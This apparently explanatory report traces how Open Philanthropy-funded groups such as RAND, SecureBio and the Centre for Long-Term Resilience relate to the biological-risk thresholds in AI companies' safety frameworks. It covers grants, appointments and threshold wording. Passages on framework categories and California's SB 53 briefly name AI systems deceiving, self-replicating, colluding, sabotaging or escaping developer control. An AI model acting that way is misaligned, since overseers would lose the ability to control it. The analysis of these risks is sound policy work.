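# Open Philanthropy-funded biosecurity groups and the place of biological risk in AI company safety frameworks

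## The funder, the research groups and the companies' safety frameworks

Since 2023 the leading artificial intelligence companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they do if a model has them. One of the most prominent is the ability to help with biological weapons. Several of the research groups that argued for including it, or that built the tests, received money from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. They include RAND, SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. This overlap raises the questions of how far these groups account for the priority that companies give to biological risk and, separately, how well the evidence supports that priority.

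### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of two older organisations. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, the two organisations began a joint project called GiveWell Labs in 2011, which became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began operating independently in 2017. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director writes that for most of its history the organisation worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By the time Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and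 was also seeking other donors.

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill helped start the movement in the late 2000s. *Giving in the Light of Reason*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, described Open Philanthropy as the movement's biggest funder.

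Moskovitz also had a financial interest in Anthropic, one of the AI companies that now publish safety frameworks. He was a major investor in its first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

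### Why the funder chose biosecurity

Open Philanthropy compared possible causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, on the reasoning that a dollar goes further where few others are giving. Tractability is how much more progress new philanthropic money could bring about.

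Staff first applied this thinking to biosecurity in a short study that GiveWell (2014) published that January. The study, now available as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, relied mainly on conversations with four people who knew the field, and staff called their investigation "rather cursory". They found no systematic estimates of the risks. They guessed that natural pandemics were the largest threat at the time, and that new biotechnology could bring greater ones over the medium or long term, as making a dangerous pathogen came to require less training.

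A year later, in early 2015, Open Philanthropy had moved biosecurity to the top of the global catastrophic risks it was considering, ahead of geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and artificial intelligence, and had made a full-time hire in the field its highest priority. Its staff judged biological threats the most likely of these risks to cause massive disruption to civilisation, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives 2015 as the start of its work in the field.

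The fullest early account of the argument from scale is *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (Zabel, 2017), a talk that Claire Zabel gave to effective altruists while on the funder's staff. She was concerned with catastrophes that could threaten the long-term future of civilisation, which she took to mean hundreds of millions or even billions of deaths. Ebola and Zika, though terrible, fall far short of that scale. She ranked deliberate attack as the biggest source of risk, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. She argued that natural disease has never brought humanity close to collapse in recent times and rarely drives other mammals extinct, and that modern medicine can produce vaccines and treatments that earlier societies lacked.

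Zabel acknowledged that deliberate biological attacks have been rare too. If a thin historical record is a reason to discount natural pandemics, it should also count against engineered ones. Her case therefore relied on trends: gene editing was improving, synthetic DNA was getting cheaper and more laboratories around the world had the relevant skills, all faster than governments could respond. These trends are a reason to expect the future to differ from the past, but they don't establish by how much. Zabel called her views preliminary and said that many people in the field would disagree with her ranking. The funder's staff still treated engineered pathogens as a greater catastrophic threat than natural ones in Coefficient Giving's *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018).

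The 2014 study gave two reasons to consider the field neglected. Less than a tenth of the roughly $5.6 billion that the US government spent on it in 2012 went to programmes devoted exclusively to biosecurity, and private money was scarce. The Sloan Foundation had spent $44 million over a decade and then left the field, and the only dedicated philanthropic programme that the staff knew of, at the Skoll Global Threats Fund, had spent about $1.5 million in 2011. Zabel added that until recently it had been nearly taboo to discuss events with more than a million deaths, and that most specialists worked on much smaller outbreaks. So the neglect was in philanthropy and in work on the most extreme outbreaks, and someone who counts all public spending on disease preparedness could fairly say that the field was not neglected at all.

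The early documents are thinnest on tractability. In 2014 the staff admitted they had no strong sense of what a new donor could do, and expected most of the work to be research and advocacy. By 2015 they saw the large public budgets as an opportunity, because a small grant that improved government spending could have a disproportionate effect. They also liked that some measures would help against both natural and engineered outbreaks. Nobody had a direct way to check these judgements. Even in 2025, Coefficient Giving named bioterrorism risk as a case where formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are of little use to its staff, who rely more on qualitative comparison.

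AI had almost no part in this reasoning. The funder treated it as a separate cause, and Zabel thought it was the larger danger to the far future. The two lines of work met only later. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could lower the barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons. The order of events matters for any account of influence, because Open Philanthropy had made biosecurity as a whole, including natural outbreaks, a priority about eight years before the first safety frameworks. By 2017, its staff's best guess was that deliberate attack was the largest biological risk. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on both biosecurity and AI when chatbots arrived.

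### The research groups

RAND is an American research institute, far older than Open Philanthropy and far larger than the other groups. The US Army Air Forces created it in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain civilian scientists who had worked on the war, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. RAND's *Our History* covers work on nuclear deterrence, health insurance, housing and the ideas behind the internet. Its Global and Emerging Risks division now studies both AI and biological threats. Governments and other public or nonprofit bodies sponsor most of RAND's research. Open Philanthropy is one of many funders, and RAND's *How We're Funded* puts the total at more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors.

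SecureBio is an American nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Its co-founder Kevin Esvelt is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who, according to GESDA's *Kevin Esvelt*, invented a form of gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. The founders planned to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, detect outbreaks early and defend people physically against infection. One team looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. Another tests AI models. Mueller and Donoughe's *SecureBio AI* (2026) reports that model documentation or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cite these tests. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, licenses tests to AI companies and has government contracts. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave its detection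 team $17.2 million. In SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, staff say that the team testing AI models has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant places no limits on what SecureBio may publish.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank with offices in Whitehall, London's government district. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded it to draw officials' attention to extreme risks that day-to-day politics crowds out. Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*, and Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. The centre advises on AI and biosecurity policy, and its *About* page lists effective altruism as one of several sources of its ideas. Its other backers include another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing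 Fund, which had given it over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Its largest known grant from Open Philanthropy, for general support, followed in August 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* lists the grant under both biosecurity and AI.

Open Philanthropy has also made biosecurity grants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks, Blueprint Biosecurity, Brown University's Pandemic Center and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

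"Funded groups" here means research and policy organisations that took Open Philanthropy money for work on biosecurity or AI. The term does not imply that the funder controls them. Even in an article about the funder's reach into government, the Washington Examiner observed that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In such cases, a grant may change how widely a view is heard without changing the view itself.

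### Frameworks and thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Suppose the staff of a company called Northgate write into their framework that a model crosses the biological threshold if it helps people with an ordinary science degree plan an attack much better than they could with a search engine. Before releasing a new model, the staff recruit a hundred such people. Half get the model and the internet, and the other half get only the internet. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who wrote which.

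If the two groups score alike, Northgate releases the model with its usual protections. If the group with the model does far better, the company must delay the release until it has added the safeguards its framework prescribes for that level. These might be filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security around the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy.

A threshold can take effect before anyone is harmed, which is its appeal. But much depends on choices made beforehand. Northgate's staff decided how much better counts as "much better", whose performance to measure, and that a written plan is a fair substitute for an attack. They also have to decide what to do with an unclear result. A company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger will act much sooner than one that waits for proof, even if both see the same data.

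Companies often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. The grouping is convenient for policy, but a test that covers only biology reveals little about the other kinds of weapon, and a CBRN threshold does not show which kind the company was worried about.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In Northgate's trial, it is the difference between the two groups' results. If 10 percent of people produce a workable plan with the internet alone and 20 percent do so with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a doubling. Giving only one of these figures may mislead readers.

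Small trials can easily miss such a gap. With fifty people in each group and the usual standard of statistical significance, Northgate's researchers would detect that doubling less than a third of the time, so a null result from a trial of this size is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what the internet, textbooks and other models already allow. It depends on uplift, how many people would attempt an attack, and whether something else would stop them later. A model could double the quality of amateurs' plans and add almost no risk if none of those amateurs could carry out the laboratory work. If a rival's freely downloadable model already gives the same help, Northgate can argue that its own adds nothing. Every other company can make the same argument, even if the models together have made the world more dangerous.

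In uplift studies, a novice is a participant with little or no training in laboratory biology. Researchers differ on how much training a novice can have, and a result for people with no science background may not hold for biology students.

Novices matter because of a long-running dispute over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. An experienced technician, for example, can often tell from the look of an experiment that something has gone wrong, without being able to write down how they know. If such skill is the main obstacle to making a weapon, a model that only produces text removes little of it. If a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a description or a photograph, it may do part of a supervisor's job. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model, can show whether the model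 gives the right diagnosis, but not whether a novice could act on it. Mueller and Donoughe, whose own organisation builds such tests, call the step from benchmark scores to real-world risk an open question.

### Cause and justification

The historical evidence on why companies gave biological risk its place in their safety frameworks consists of grants, appointments, drafts, dates and participants' accounts. There are also rival explanations, such as governments' own long-standing fear of biological weapons. Whether the priority is justified is a separate question about models, people and pathogens, and the relevant evidence comes from experiments, tests, recorded attacks and forecasts.

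Whether funded groups persuaded AI companies to worry about biological risk is a separate question from whether the worry is well founded. The groups might have persuaded the companies and turn out to be right, or the companies might have reached the concern without outside help and be wrong. Proof that a grantmaker paid for an idea is not evidence that the idea is false, and a strong experiment published in 2026 cannot explain a decision that a company made in 2023.

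Funding still affects how the evidence should be read. When the people who warned of a danger also designed the tests for it, their choice of task and comparison deserves a closer look, and a similar result from researchers with other funders is stronger evidence than a second result from researchers with the same funder. The same caution applies to tests that AI companies run or pay for, since a company has commercial reasons to find its own model safe enough to release.

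## What the frameworks say about biological risk, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies covered biological weapons from the start.

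The documents allow a check on four of the senses in which biology could be the leading risk category. Every framework might include it while some leave out other dangers, its threshold might be more precise than the others, companies might run more tests for it, or it might have been the first category to lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. The other main categories are cyberattack, persuasion and automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers and could make progress too fast for people to check.

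### How the biological thresholds changed

Anthropic has revised its framework most often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Google DeepMind lists four versions, and OpenAI has made one major revision, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). Most versions have a lower threshold for helping people with modest training make known weapons, and some have a higher one, usually for helping experts make new weapons. The table paraphrases the main changes in wording.

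| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse (no separate biological threshold) | None yet |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use CBRN weapons | None yet |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Unchanged | Substantially uplifts a moderately resourced state weapons programme |
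| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | As in 2.0, but for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Helps an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one |
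| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Helps a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Significantly helps an expert to develop new ones |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Significantly helps a poorly resourced actor, with a substantial rise in the ability to cause mass casualties | None |
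| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse of any kind, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Biological risk did not have its own threshold until October 2024, when Anthropic began defining dangerous abilities separately from the safeguards they required.

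The lower threshold has hardly changed since. It still concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", which gives testers some idea of whom to recruit. Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold in May 2026, changing it from a test of uplift to a test of substitution. A model crossed the 2025 version if it would substantially improve what a state programme could do. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise mean hiring one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon in question must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

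The change from a test of uplift to a test of substitution affects the result. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That finding would have weighed heavily under the uplift test, but it does not decide the result under the substitution test. Anthropic said it made the change to track more closely the threat it was worried about. There is a case for that, since nearly any capable research tool gives experts some uplift, but the newer test is still harder to fail.

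OpenAI's two thresholds are called High and Critical. Under the second version of its framework, published in 2025, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. That version also introduced a fixed baseline, under which testers compare the novice's results with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic likewise measures its higher threshold against a world with only the best models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company cannot argue that its model adds no risk because rivals' current models already give the same help.

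Google DeepMind moved away from describing the attacker in its thresholds. The first version of its framework had separate biological thresholds for amateurs and experts. The second put both into a single CBRN threshold, and the third defined that threshold by the expected harm in a set of reference scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the change as a way to reserve the strictest governance for critical threats. The new threshold may well be a better measure of danger, since a small increase in many people's abilities can matter more than a large increase in a few people's. But its wording doesn't include the scenarios or the company's estimates, which an outsider would need to tell whether a model has crossed it.

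In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that October, has separate CBRN assessments for the tracked and critical levels.

### From commitments to recommendations

Anthropic has loosened its framework's commitments about what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Through 2025 the company committed not to train or deploy a model without suitable safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

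For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic's own commitments nearly match its recommendations for the industry. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it already has, including software that blocks dangerous exchanges, vetting for users who need exemptions, and controls against theft of the model's weights. For the higher threshold, its recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own commitments. Anthropic would extend the same protections to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threats. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale.

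Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. That reasoning applies to every catastrophic risk in the policy, so it doesn't show that Anthropic now cares less about biology. But Anthropic says that, alone, it "cannot commit to following" the most demanding response to new biological weapons. It would delay development in some circumstances, for example if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them could show that they had contained the risk.

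Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model without appropriate mitigations if it had reached a critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). In July 2026 she said that none had reached that level.

### Categories that companies added and dropped

The other categories have been less stable. OpenAI began with four: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, in that order. The 2025 version has three and puts biological and chemical capabilities first, ahead of cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of "research categories", which The Decoder reported are for dangers that the company understands less well or cannot yet test properly.

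OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework altogether, arguing that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI companies' safety documents, found this unconvincing and pointed out that OpenAI's own Critical level had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. He conceded that some of the remedies lie with society, but argued that OpenAI should still watch for such a model. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025).

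Automated AI research has become more prominent in the frameworks. Anthropic added it in October 2024, saying it could bring fast, unpredictable advances and outpace the company's ability to assess new dangers. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its broad autonomy category with one for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind had a category for AI research from the beginning, and in 2026 merged it with its category for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research.

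None of the four is for cyberattack, which Anthropic had listed in 2024 as an ability to investigate, without setting a threshold. The company still treats cyberattack as a serious danger in practice, so the policy's list alone is an incomplete guide to its priorities. The general-release version of its November 2026 model has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and only vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

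Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from their main thresholds, while Google DeepMind has expanded its coverage from biology alone to all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Biological weapons are the only category that all three have covered throughout.

### Other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by late 2025. They include Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft but no Chinese company. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the consultancy Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models. The table describes all five documents as they stood in 2025.

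| Developer | Biological threshold | Other categories | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model significantly helps with, or uniquely enables, an attack scenario, such as low-skilled people obtaining known biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | No release if the help is significant; a halt to development if the model uniquely enables the attack |
| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted requests | Cyberattack, loss of control | Safeguards that keep the rate below that level |
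| Amazon | The model gives a non-expert enough help, beyond public tools, to produce and use a CBRN weapon reliably | Cyberattack, automated AI research | No deployment without suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | The model gives significant uplift to someone trying to develop and use a CBRN weapon | Cyberattack, advanced autonomy (including AI research) | Safeguards before deployment; a pause if the company cannot reduce the risk enough |
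| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable biological or chemical risk | Cyberattack, persuasion, automated AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion | Controlled deployment past the yellow line; suspension past the red |

Only xAI gives a number, the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. That share depends on how well the company has trained the model to refuse. A very capable model that refuses reliably would pass, as would a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. The other developers assess what a model could do for an attacker, which is closer to the danger but much harder to measure.

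Eight developers include a biological category in their frameworks, but they did not decide independently that the danger deserves one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the companies wrote their frameworks after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and Anthropic said it hoped others would draw on its example.

### Where law names biological weapons

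Since 2025 some companies have had to include biological risk. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The first covers models that make it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or that let them do significantly more harm. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

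California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing something the law lists, which includes giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control.

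Both texts require companies to address biological risk and cyberattack, but neither sets the level of model ability at which a company must act. The Code has signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk, and California requires companies to describe the thresholds they use. Because both texts came after the first frameworks, they cannot explain why companies chose biology in 2023.

Anthropic handles these duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has widened what the company reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares the model's performance in a simulated influence campaign with a threshold for harmful manipulation. That threshold is not in the Responsible Scaling Policy and apparently comes from the compliance framework, which covers the EU Code. Outside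 rules can therefore lead a company to test for persuasion even when its own safety policy does not cover it.

### How far biology leads

The comparison below covers the three companies and the five other developers. The test counts come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1.

| Measure | Biology | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that include it | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
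| Precision of threshold | Often describes the attacker and the harm; rarely a number | Describes the kind of attack; no deciding score | Numbers for speed and cost | Broad description |
| Tests in the system card | 7 tests, about 16 pages | 4 tests, about 14 pages | 4 kinds of evidence, about 9 pages | 1 test, about 2 pages |
| First stronger safeguards | Anthropic, May 2025; OpenAI, July 2025 | Later at OpenAI; first early warning at Google | Extra risk reports at Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

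The frameworks include biology clearly more often than persuasion and slightly more often than cyberattack. By this measure, biology and cyberattack are the two standard categories. Biology leads cyberattack only because Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities anyway.

The thresholds for biological risk are less precise than those for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement involves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time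 it took in 2024. The biological thresholds depend on words such as "significantly". Anthropic's testers set target scores for individual biological tests, but no score by itself determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Even with numbers, however, it is hard to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic revised its research threshold twice between April and July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to put into practice. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed neither that threshold nor the one for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed about biology but disagreed about research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate does not directly show whether the threshold was crossed, because faster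 research does not produce an equal increase in the rate at which models improve. On biology, he complained that the scores keep going up and nobody outside the company knows how high they would have to go to cross the threshold.

Biology has more tests than cyber, but this does not by itself show that it is the more serious risk. A danger that is hard to measure will attract more tests than an equally serious one that is easy to measure. Testers can let a model attack a practice computer and see whether it gets in, but they cannot let anyone build a weapon, so they have to infer the biological risk from written questions, design tasks, expert panels and exercises with harmless substitutes. The placement of the tests is a little more informative. Anthropic reports its biological tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy and gives cyber its own chapter elsewhere. In Google's report on Gemini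 4 Argon, CBRN comes first among the misuse risks and takes up about ten pages, with cybersecurity next.

Biology was the first risk category to change companies' behaviour, which is the strongest evidence for its lead over the others. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. Both companies acted under uncertainty, so their decisions reflect their caution about biology as well as the models' capabilities.

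Google, by contrast, issued its first early warning for cyberattack, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. A warning for CBRN followed that August, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. An early warning means a model may be approaching a critical level, not that it has reached one. Even so, the order suggests that biological risk came first at the other two companies partly because of where each had set its thresholds.

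Since then, the other categories have been catching up with biology. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its AI research threshold. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. By September, its tests still placed Claude Opus 5.5 at the lower biology threshold, not the higher one. At OpenAI, cyber risk has moved further up the scale. The company had rated several models High for cyber, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer one.

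## Grants, appointments and drafting work

In April and May 2023, a few months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, Open Philanthropy made two large grants to RAND, one for work on AI and one for biosecurity. It was already funding SecureBio. Grants are the best-documented link between Open Philanthropy and these groups, because the funder publishes them. News reports and government records cover most of the appointments. Evidence about who drafted which government policy is much scarcer, and most of it comes from critics or the groups themselves.

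### Grants to the three main groups

The table separates biosecurity grants from AI grants, using the funder's labels. Most figures come from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures grant pages. The September 2025 gift appears in *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), an entry in Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database that draws on the funder's site.

| Area | Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Source |
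|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Probably November 2022 | SecureBio, research on risks from advanced biotechnology | $1,420,937 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Biosecurity | May 2023 | RAND, biosecurity research and training | $14 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Biosecurity | Probably August 2023 | SecureBio, early warning of outbreaks | $570,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Biosecurity | November 2024 | SecureBio, general support | $4 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
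| Biosecurity | February 2025 | SecureBio, sequencing to detect new pathogens | $3.43 million | Good Ventures |
| AI | April 2023 | RAND, technology fellowships and research | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| AI | October 2023 | RAND, emerging technology | $10.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| AI | April 2024 | RAND, technology fellowships and research | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| AI | August 2024 | RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $6 million | Good Ventures |
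| AI | March 2025 | SecureBio, expert scores on its virology test | $37,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI | May 2025 | RAND, emerging technology | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| AI | September 2025 | RAND, AI evaluation and testing | $10 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Both | August 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, general support | £4 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |

The size of RAND's biosecurity gift is less certain than the table suggests. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* put it at $10 million, but the funder's page lists $14 million. Open Philanthropy probably added to the gift later, as it did with its gift for SecureBio's early warning project, which it raised from $340,000 to $570,000. Tax filings fit the higher figure. According to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of those filings,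 Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, and the five gifts in the table for those years add up to $38.5 million. This is not conclusive, because Open Philanthropy also gave RAND an unknown amount in July 2024.

The table lists $51 million for RAND, $37 million of it labeled as AI. The labels are only a rough guide to what the money funded. RAND studies AI and biological threats in the same division, so some of the AI money may have paid for work on both. The funder also counted a grant for SecureBio's virology test as AI spending.

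Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to use at least six of the seven gifts, and he assigned them to specific programmes. In 2024 the funder's staff explained that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, including at the White House, had impressed them. Good Ventures supplied more than three quarters of the $50 million in grants to RAND that Grantable found in tax filings for 2020 to 2024. Open Philanthropy was therefore by far RAND's largest private grantmaker, but it was not RAND's main source of income, because government contracts, which those filings leave out, pay for most of RAND's research.

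SecureBio received about $9.5 million, nearly all of it for biosecurity, including $4 million for detecting outbreaks. Its only grant in the table specifically for testing AI is the $37,000 to measure how well virologists do on its test when working as a group. Open Philanthropy gave another $18,550 for a public dashboard of models' biology scores. These small sums understate Open Philanthropy's support for the testing work, because SecureBio can spend general support on any team. The AI team also secured its multi-year Coefficient Giving grant in 2025, but Mueller and Donoughe do not give the amount.

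Open Philanthropy also supported some of the same people indirectly. It gave the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, $5.3 million over three years for a shared workspace in Boston. The biosecurity teams there included the laboratory of Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's co-founder.

Open Philanthropy granted the Centre for Long-Term Resilience £4 million in August 2024 and offered to match other donations up to a further £3 million. All three leading companies had already published frameworks by then, so the grant cannot have paid for any earlier work by the centre to influence them.

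Other biosecurity organisations received comparable sums. In roughly the six months to March 2025, Good Ventures recorded $6.53 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $900,000 for Blueprint Biosecurity. The programme has since grown, and Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026.

### Appointments at the companies

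Much of the argument about the funder's influence concerns Matheny. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy funded the think tank almost entirely, giving $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner, and then became president of RAND.

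In September 2023, the month Anthropic released its first framework, Matheny also joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five outsiders who help choose its directors. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake as a trustee. According to Anthropic, he stepped down that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, still described him as a trustee in a September 2024 letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), but his only source for this was Anthropic's announcement from a year earlier.

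Luke Muehlhauser was a closer link between the funder and Anthropic. In autumn 2023 he was both a senior AI policy staff member at Open Philanthropy and one of Anthropic's four directors. He later recommended at least two of the gifts to RAND. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moskovitz, whose investment in Anthropic was publicly known by then, told Politico that he would put any returns back into philanthropy. Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy or its grantees were acting for financial gain.

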